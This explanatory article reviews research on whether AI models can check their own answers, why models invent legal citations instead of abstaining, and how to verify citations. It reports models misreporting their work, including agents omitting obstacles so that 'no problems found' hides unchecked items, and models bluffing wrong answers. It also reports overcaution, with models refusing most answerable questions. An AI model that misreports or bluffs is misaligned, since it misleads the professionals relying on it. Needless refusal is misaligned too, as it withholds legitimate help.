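*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these explanations on six open models that can read images, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Three specialise in medicine. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Then, in a fresh conversation, it received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

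On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset pairs, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected right ones.

A model might accept its own errors simply because it is lenient with all errors. To test this, the researchers next had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that all six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at a ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

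Models accept their own mistakes partly because they tend to prefer their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. Most of that average came from Gemma 4, though, and two of the six models had a slightly stronger preference for their right answers.

Anchoring explains less than one might expect, because most of the errors came back even when the model could not see its earlier answer. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. By a stricter count, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. Misreading the image is probably not the whole explanation either. In a separate test, five models received the fact about the image that settled the question, but only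 about 60% of their verdicts were right. Jin and colleagues leave the cause of the own-error effect open, naming shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities.

The evidence on agreeableness is harder to interpret. One model, Phi-4, had given two different answers to each of 255 questions. When the researchers asked it about each answer separately, it accepted both in 187 cases. Where the two answers were simply yes and no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. The model may have been agreeing to please, or it may have been unable to see the difference in the image.

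Many systems feed a model's verdict on its answer back to it so that it can improve the answer. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, the model ended up accepting a wrong answer in 66.9% to 96.0% of the cases where its first answer was wrong, and the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

### A narrower question

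The same researchers designed a fix called MirageCheck, which replaces "Is this correct?" with a question about one visible detail. Suppose the model has answered that a shadow lies in the left lung and has accepted that answer. It first solves the problem again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time answers that the shadow is in the right lung. It then compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as "On which side is the shadow?" In a fresh conversation, the model gets the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it finds. Finally, the model reads that record and picks the answer it supports, without being told which came first. If it picks the second answer, the system withdraws its approval of the first.

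MirageCheck accepted 40% to 45% of wrong answers, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, compared with 71% to 73% for the plain question and about 59% for the best competing method. Some of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. On one dataset, the share of right answers rejected rose from 15% to 31%. A fairer measure is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. By that measure, MirageCheck reached about 60%, compared with about 56% for the plain question and 50% for guessing.

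MirageCheck needs about nine requests to the model per question. In a comparison on two datasets, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote of nine plain checks accepted 76%. In the five-round loop, accuracy with MirageCheck ended at 41.3%, almost where it started, so the method kept the answers from getting worse but did not improve them.

The idea might also work for text. A lawyer could ask in a new chat which party won a case, instead of asking whether a summary of the case is right. Jin and colleagues did not test this, and a model that has learned the wrong outcome would presumably still give the wrong answer.

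### Text and larger models

Medical images are a hard case for small models. Five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones. But the own-error effect does appear in text. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. They measured how much accuracy rises from keeping only the answers a checker accepts. If 60% of all answers are right and 70% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 10 percentage points.

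Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of another model in the same family, such as a larger Llama model checking a smaller one, and most from checking those of a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own work. They were more likely to approve their own wrong answers, though slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models have less to gain because they already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

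There is less evidence on the strongest commercial models. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve problems from recent mathematics olympiads. They paid experts to mark all 1,860 steps of the solutions, then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with an average success rate of 86.5% across right and wrong steps. Weaker checkers accepted most of the wrong steps. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44% of the wrong steps and GPT-4.1 about 14%.

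GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst at catching errors in Gemini's proofs. Gemini may tend to accept its own errors, but that wouldn't explain GPT-5's result, and Gemini's errors may just have been harder to spot. All these models date from 2025, so how strongly the current flagship models tend to accept their own errors is an open question.

### Can a model correct itself?

Researchers have argued about whether models can correct their own mistakes since 2023, when a method called Self-Refine had models criticise and rewrite their own answers. Later that year, Huang and colleagues replied with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. As Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models without outside feedback struggle to verify their own reasoning and often make their answers worse. When answers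 do improve, it is often just because the model has had another try.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that noticing an error and fixing it are largely separate abilities. Li gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems each and asked them to review the ones they got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors but fixed only 27% of them when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%, apparently by solving the problem again without noticing a mistake.

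DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, fixed the smallest share of its errors, 5 of 30. Li suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak ones make arithmetic mistakes. That is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to establish it, and the models themselves sorted the errors into types. Li also gave the models only wrong solutions to review, so the study can't show how many right answers a review would change to wrong ones.

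Samanta and colleagues measured both in eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time and then judged whether its answer was right. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and resumed from the point before it. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, the models could evidently correct many of them, and this procedure raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points.

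Without that help, the models had to rely on their own verdicts, and as the rounds went on they rejected a growing share of the correct answers they were still checking. Selection probably explains part of this. An answer leaves the loop as soon as the model accepts it, so the model has already doubted any correct answer that remains.

Even so, the loop corrected 10.8% of the answers that began wrong and made wrong 3.9% of those that began right. The net effect depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. At these rates, a model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 gains about two, one that starts with roughly 73 breaks even, and one that starts with 90 loses about two. A stronger model would probably have better rates, and the models with the most reliable verdicts gained the most. But someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason not to keep asking "Are you sure?"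 and accepting every change.

Training can improve models' verdicts on answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen models on mathematics. One version earned rewards for answering correctly, and the other for correctly judging answers it had already written, half of them right and half wrong. They then tested how well each version judged a different model's solutions.

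| Model size | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to answer questions had mixed effects on their ability to judge answers. Training them to judge improved that ability every time, although in the largest model the two kinds of training produced almost equal results. The models trained to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to answer, and with shorter reasoning. Chen and colleagues could train models to judge because a program compared each answer with a known solution and labelled it right or wrong. Nobody has such a program for most legal or medical questions, so experts would have to supply the labels.

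### A theorem about detection

Labelled errors also matter in theory. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what a detector can learn if it sees only true statements. Their model is a game with these parts:

- a list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each of which is the set of statements that are true in that world
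- the real world, K, which is somewhere on the list, though the detector doesn't know where
- G, the set of statements that the language model produces

The model hallucinates if G, the set of statements it can produce, contains even one statement outside K, the set of true statements. At each step the detector receives one more true statement, and every true statement appears eventually. The detector can check whether a particular statement is true in a particular possible world, and whether the language model would produce it. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, and gets no feedback on the guess. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, regardless of which world is real, what the model produces, and the order in which the true statements arrive.

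A detector that sees only true examples can fail because it cannot distinguish something that doesn't exist from something it hasn't seen yet. Suppose a court numbers its decisions 1, 2, 3 and so on. The list may stop at some number, such as 10 or 500, or it may go on for ever. The language model cites every number. An opponent shows the detector new decisions until it guesses "no hallucination", which it must eventually do because the list may be endless. The opponent then repeats old decisions until the detector guesses "hallucination", which it must also do because the list may have stopped there. Then the opponent goes back to showing new decisions, and the cycle repeats. The detector keeps changing its answer for ever, even though every decision eventually appears and the model never cites a false one.

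Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when the detector could work out from true examples which world is real. A detector that knows the real world can check the model's statements against it one by one. To prove the converse, they take a list of possible worlds and treat each as if it were a language model. They discard worlds that lack a true example already given, and use the detector to discard worlds that contain falsehoods. Eventually, the first world left on the list is the real one. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that few lists of worlds allow this kind of identification.

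A detector can work in the example that Karbasi and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem, although they say that none can. The possible worlds in the example are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the smallest number shown so far eventually reveals which one is real. The proof of the theorem does not depend on this example.

Labelled falsehoods change the result by making detection possible for every list of worlds. In the second version of the game, the detector eventually receives every possible statement, each marked true or false. It checks whether the model would produce any of the statements marked false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements eventually appears, marked false, and the detector is correct from then on.

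Little follows from either theorem about a checker that a law firm might buy. The first rules out a detector that always ends up right about whether a model *ever* produces a falsehood. It doesn't rule out one that catches 80% of invented citations, or cover a checker that can look cases up. The second gives the detector unlimited time and assumes that all the labels are correct. Its detector amounts to a growing list of known falsehoods, so it misses a newly invented case until somebody labels it false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

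### How much a second model adds

If a model favours its own errors, checking its work with a different model can help, but less so when the two tend to miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 40% of false citations and their misses are independent, only 16% of false citations are missed by both (0.4 × 0.4). The figure rises to 40% if they miss the same citations, because the second checker then catches nothing the first missed. In general, the share missed by both is 0.16 + 0.24 × r, where r is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical).

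Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured such correlations among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to checking whether a source supports a claim. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. With that correlation, two checkers that each miss 40% of mistakes would both miss about 25%. The second checker is worth having, but it would catch well under half of the mistakes the first one missed.

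More models add less and less. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that *k* correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent models, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the majority vote of nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

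Kohli's test deliberately included many sentences on which human readers disagree and counted the majority view as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But models also share errors on other kinds of question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

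The best evidence from law comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without search. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though the paper doesn't explain how this figure was calculated. A vote among all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's lower score to the shared errors. Another reason is surely that the vote gave the weakest models, which scored under 60%, the same weight as the strongest.

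For someone who has to sign the result, a second checker is also better used to raise objections than to vote. A lawyer can look up every citation that either model objects to, which catches every error that at least one of them notices but also produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 10% of good citations, the two together flag between 10% and 19%.

Professionals therefore have good reason to look up a claim when models disagree about it, but agreement is only weak grounds for skipping the check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels of seven models and found that they erred more often when the vote was close. Replacing one vote with a separate verification signal raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on votes that split four to three. But in the main experiment, those close votes produced only 199 of the panel's 569 errors. The other 370 had larger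 majorities, and a lawyer who looked up only disputed citations would miss any error the models made unanimously.

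## Getting a model to admit doubt instead of inventing an answer

If ChatGPT had told Steven Schwartz that it knew of no case on his point, nobody would have had to catch the invented *Varghese* case later. Researchers call it *abstention* when a model says "I do not know" or "I cannot verify this" instead of answering. Every current chatbot can abstain, but how often it does depends largely on its training, and the usual way of scoring models rewards answering over abstaining.

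### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Kalai and colleagues compare them to school exams on which a blank scores zero and a lucky guess earns full marks. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. If it leaves those 40 blank, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, and loses no points for the wrong answers. A company that chooses between versions of a model by their scores will therefore favor the one that guesses.

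Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Under plain marking, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so any chance at all makes a guess worthwhile. Now take off *w* points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × w

which is above zero only when p is greater than w / (1 + w). With a penalty of 1 point, answering pays above 50% confidence. With 3 points it pays above 75%, and with 9 above 90%.

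| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to include an instruction in each question to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses a stated number of points. (They give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) Some national exams, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine, have used penalties of this kind. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for choosing between caution and a best guess.

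They also looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. They argue that adding a few specialist hallucination tests won't change much while the main tests reward bluffing. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess still scores better than no answer when the search finds nothing convincing.

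The argument shows what the marking rewards, but not how strongly marks shape a finished product. Companies can still train models to be cautious, even if it loses them points. Leaderboards have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy in a test of factual knowledge and another 5% on admitting ignorance instead of giving wrong answers. Under those weights, a model that gets half the questions right and leaves the rest blank would gain from guessing at one of the blanks only if it were more than 50% sure of the answer.

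### Asking for cases from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models for legal authorities without giving them anything to search. The 23,646 test items come from 1,000 recent US court opinions. In one task, the model reads a lawyer's account of a client's problem, based on a real opinion, and must list the authorities the court cited. In another, it gets two to four of those authorities and must supply the rest.

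No model scored above 7 out of 100 on either task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both, with 6.80 and 6.35. Size helped a little. Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 on the first task with 70 billion parameters and 1.47 with 8 billion. Legal training didn't help much, as SaulLM-54B, a model built for law, scored 3.77.

These scores look worse than they are. The measure, F1, combines precision and recall, so if a court cited twenty cases and a model names five, only one of which the court cited, the model scores just 8 out of 100. A real and useful case also counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it. A score of 6.80 therefore doesn't mean the model made up 93% of its citations.

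When the models failed, it was hardly ever because they abstained. Chen and colleagues took every answer that scored 40 or less on these two tasks and on a third task, identifying the case behind an anonymous set of facts, and counted how many named a specific case or citation. The share was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for the other, GPT-5 mini.

The instructions probably contributed, because they told the model to act as a legal research expert and list the citations directly. But a lawyer who types "give me more cases" is asking for much the same thing.

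### High scores for finding errors

The same models did much better when they were given a citation and only had to judge it. Chen and colleagues conclude that verifying is easier than generating, which fits the difference between writing and judging that other researchers have found. But the marking scheme Chen and colleagues used makes their conclusion hard to trust.

In the error-detection task, the model reads a paragraph with one citation and decides whether it is correct. In the altered versions, the researchers had changed the volume, the page or the reporter series, so that 973 S.W.2d 485, for example, became 972 S.W.2d 485. The marks out of five were:

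| Paragraph | Model finds no error | Model reports an error | Model reports it and gives the right citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct citation | 5 | 2 | – |
| Altered citation | 1 | 2 | 5 |

About half the paragraphs are probably correct and half altered, because the researchers made both versions from the same originals, but the paper doesn't give the split. If so, a model that always answers "no error" scores 60 out of 100, and one that always answers "error" but never supplies the right citation scores 40.

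DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 58.11, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44.87. The small model is unlikely to know more about the Federal Reporter. More likely, it marked almost every paragraph as correct, while Claude marked almost every paragraph as containing an error. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, close to what a constant answer of "error" would earn. Other mixtures of right and wrong verdicts could produce the same averages, so testing this explanation would require separate results for correct and altered paragraphs.

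SaulLM-54B is the exception, with a score of 75.59. A model that judged every paragraph correctly but never supplied the right citation would score only 70, so SaulLM-54B must have corrected some citations.

Another task asks whether a lawyer can cite a certain case for a certain principle. Scores ranged from 67 to 96, but the question can give away the answer. One item describes what the Utah Supreme Court held in the estate of Gordon Warren Womack, then asks whether to cite an unrelated Kansas hospital case for that principle, which a careful reader with no legal knowledge could answer correctly.

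None of these schemes has a mark for "I cannot verify this citation". The bottom mark goes to irrelevant or missing answers, so an honest refusal may earn less than a wrong verdict. When the task was to identify a case from its facts, naming the wrong one earned two marks out of five, even though the benchmark was designed to expose confident guessing. Eighteen of the models scored between 34 and 44 on that task, about what they would get by naming the wrong case every time.

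### Telling the model not to guess

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to admit when it is unsure. Chen and colleagues repeated the two citation-listing tasks with an added instruction telling the model not to guess if it was not certain of the exact citation, but to state that it could not verify it and explain the legal issue without inventing anything. They tried this on three open models, with 9,798 questions for each. The table shows the share of low-scoring answers that still named a specific authority.

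| Model | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The instruction made two of the models abstain about a third of the time and had almost no effect on the third. It didn't make any of them more accurate. Fully correct answers stayed at or near zero, so the test can't show how many correct citations a more knowledgeable model would withhold after the same instruction.

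A lawyer might as well tell the model not to guess, since this takes only a sentence in the prompt. But all three models still named an authority in more than 60% of their failures after being told not to guess, so the citations need the same checking. Demir cites similar findings from a study of legal argument, in which most models kept producing arguments when the facts gave no basis for one, even though the researchers had told them to stop in that case.

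### When the right authority is missing

Demir's own experiment, run in October 2026, gave models an easier way to admit doubt. It used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, but the short description of what that case decided has been removed. The model has to pick the missing description from five candidates, four of which come from other cases with similar wording.

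In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one, so all five were wrong. Every item also had a sixth option, that none of the others applied. One passage, for example, discussed a remedy that seemed better for the appellant in hindsight. The true holding had been removed, and all six chatbot-style models chose a holding from a different case, about claims and remedies raised too late.

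Demir compared these six models with four *decision models*, a type of product that appeared in September 2026. A decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows how often each model picked a holding when none was right, and how often it chose "none" when the right holding was listed. The last column, calculated from the published accuracy figures, is the share of all 5,314 items on which the model picked a wrong holding, whether or not the right one was listed.

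| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right | Wrong holding, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
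| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

Overall, Jev gave a wrong holding almost as often as Gemini did (last column), although it looks the safest by the first measure. This is because Jev picked a wrong holding more often than Gemini when the right one was on the list. Jev also declined to answer about one in four of the questions that had an answer.

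The generative models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may do better. But the sixth option included an explicit warning that the right answer might be missing, which a lawyer's question usually lacks.

Asking for a confidence score was no substitute. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding for 60% of the items that had no correct answer, and its average stated confidence in these wrong choices was 91%. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence removed many of the errors, but users would have to test the model on questions with known answers to know that the threshold should be that high.

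### How often current models guess

The best figures for the strongest models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. When the test appeared, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026 and dropped those that had become too easy.

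The "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis measures differs greatly between companies. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In October, Artificial Analysis found rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

It would be easy to read this as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 59% of the time, which is false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

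wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate excludes correct answers. It measures only what a model does when it fails to answer correctly, so a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate but make few errors.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% incomplete or unanswered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%. A weaker model that got 20% right, got 16% wrong and declined the other 64% would have a rate of only 20%, yet it would give more false answers than Fable. Of the answers it did give, 44% would be wrong, compared with about 13% for Fable.

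LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the list, 8%, but it is a tiny model that can't know very much. A buyer should therefore ask for both accuracy and the hallucination rate, and use them to work out what share of the answers a model gives are wrong.

Rates have fallen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra in September, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave 88% for Google's leading model of late 2025. Those results come from the older questions, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain a drop from 88% to 4%. Google has apparently trained its models to decline to answer, which suggests that a company can resist the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

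The reasoning-effort setting matters as well as the model. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium. That is a single comparison, but it fits with AbstentionBench, a study Demir cites, which found that training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies' published rules differ less than these figures do. Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that sets out how its Claude models should behave and why, says Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do in a task, as a conscientious professional would be.

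OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has listed honesty and transparency as one of its five central values since it was reorganised in October 2026. Earlier versions ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Plain right-or-wrong marking gives the last three the same score.

When both companies' leading models don't get the right answer, they still give a wrong one at least half the time instead of admitting doubt. The documents describe the developers' goals, and a law firm shouldn't treat them as evidence of how a product behaves.

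### Training models to admit doubt

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites two of the main attempts to train models to admit doubt. R-Tuning, from 2024, identifies the training questions a model gets wrong, then teaches it to express uncertainty about them. TruthRL gives a model one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and deducts one for a false answer. This teaches the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, according to the formula for *w*, and that threshold is far too low for a court filing.

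Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded the model for an accurate statement of its confidence as well as for a correct answer. The model states a confidence *q*. It loses (1 − q)² if its answer is right and q² if the answer is wrong, a penalty known as the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average loss is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

and this is smallest when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.57 on average if it claims to be 90% sure, but only 0.21 if it claims 30%. Exaggeration stops paying. The method made models better calibrated without making them less accurate.

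Demir tried a cheaper method, training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to copy Jev's probabilities on 10,000 CaseHOLD items. Training took 90 minutes on one graphics card and cut the average gap between Qwen's probabilities and the true rate of correct answers from about 50 percentage points to 2.5. Qwen also picked up Jev's excessive caution and declined 24.6% of the questions that had a right answer. A version trained on the correct answers instead declined only 7.2% of these questions, but it picked a holding more often when none was right (38.1% against 31.2%). A firm that can't send client documents to an outside company could run either version on its own machines.

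Other work aims to get models to admit faults after answering. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a model write a separate report on whether its answer had followed the instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't lower the reward for the answer. The model often admitted faults that its answer had hidden, and training improved this modestly. Such a report can only reveal faults that the model recognises, so it is better suited to catching skipped steps than an invented court case that the model takes to be real.

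Skipped steps matter more as professionals hand whole tasks to agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Even so, a lawyer who has an agent check forty citations should ask it to list those it couldn't open. Otherwise, a report of "no problems found" may include citations the agent never checked.

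### When caution costs too much

Before its training, Qwen3-8B picked a holding for only 21.8% of the questions that had no right one, a lower rate than any of the ten models in Demir's main comparison. The rate was low because the model answered "none" to most questions, including 58.1% of those that had a right answer. Refusing most questions is an easy way to get a low error rate, but a tool that does this is of little use.

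How much refusal is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be. Demir counts each wrong citation as equal to *k* needless reviews, where a needless review means that a person looks up an item although the right holding was on the list. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 needless reviews per 100 items. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, there were 9.4 wrong citations and 12.7 needless reviews. Adding the second model raised the cost by about 1% and prevented nine wrong citations per 100 items, but caused about ten more needless reviews. This is worthwhile if *k* is slightly above 1, and for a lawyer who could face sanctions it is far higher. A person would have to review more than 12.7 items per 100, though, because the study counts a flagged item as a success, not a needless review, when no holding on the list was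 right.

Demanding more safety leaves the user with more to check. With *k* at 10, which by the earlier formula means answering only above 91% confidence, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent over half of all items to a person. Wrong citations fell to about 2% or less, but the lawyer again had to do most of the reading. Demir knows of no study that has measured *k* for legal research, and thinks that the lawyer or firm should choose the setting, not the vendor. That seems right, since one person may use the tool to draft an internal memo and another to file an appeal. The best setting can be different again for a doctor, because looking up a dose takes time that a patient may not have.

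A model can also admit doubt about part of an answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as alternatives to a flat "I don't know". They give the example of answering "sometime in autumn" when the exact birthday is uncertain. Asked a legal question, a model could explain the rule and name the courts that have probably dealt with it, without giving a citation. That would have given Schwartz something to search for instead of an invented case, *Varghese*, to cite.

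## Checking that a cited source exists

Court cases are recorded, so a lawyer can check whether one exists without relying on a model's memory. The invented *Varghese* decision that Steven Schwartz cited would have failed this check, because its number belonged to another case. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the case may be invented or may be missing from the database.

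### The procedure

The same six steps work for a lawyer with a search box and for a program that checks hundreds of briefs:

1. List every citation in the document, with its case name, volume, reporter (the series of law reports), first page, court and year.
2. Put each one into standard form, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644".
3. Look it up by volume, reporter and page.
4. Compare the name, court, year and number in the database with those in the document.
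5. If the search finds nothing or any detail differs, try a second source.
6. Record the citation as found, mismatched or unresolved, and note where the search took place.

A checker needs "unresolved" as a verdict because otherwise it has to call every case it can't find either real or fake.

CourtListener, the free database of US court opinions, has a lookup service that handles the first three steps. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* explains how it works. The user sends up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. A program called Eyecite extracts and standardises the citations. The service then looks for each one among 18.1 million citations and returns a code for it.

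| Code | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation matches a case | Compare the name, court and year |
| 300 | It matches more than one case | Use the name to choose between them |
| 400 | It looks like a citation, but the reporter is unknown ("33 Umbrella 422") | Look for a typing error, then suspect an invention |
| 404 | The form is valid, but the database has no match | Try a second source |
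| 429 | The request contained more than 250 citations, and the service did not look this one up | Send it again |

A 200 status code only confirms that some case has that number, and a program that ignores 429 codes will pass citations that were never looked up. The service also skips statutes and law journals, so it would not flag an invented statute. Old abbreviations can be ambiguous too. "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and it matches a real case in two of them.

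### One citation, step by step

One citation that Liu and colleagues classed as hallucinated is *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). It is in standard form and points to a decision starting on page 348 from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

In Westlaw, 995 F.2d 348 leads to the Second Circuit's *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* (1993). The decision starts on page 346, and the page markers in Judge McLaughlin's opinion put page 348 near the beginning. CourtListener's free lookup might not find the case from that citation, because it seems to need the first page. In a test run that Liu and colleagues published, the lookup found a Supreme Court decision at 130 S. Ct. 599 but returned nothing for page 608 of the same decision. If it also returns nothing for 995 F.2d 348, a hasty checker will conclude that there is no such page. Trying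 the pages just before it would turn up *Malcolm*.

| Detail | In the citation | In the records |
|---|---|---|
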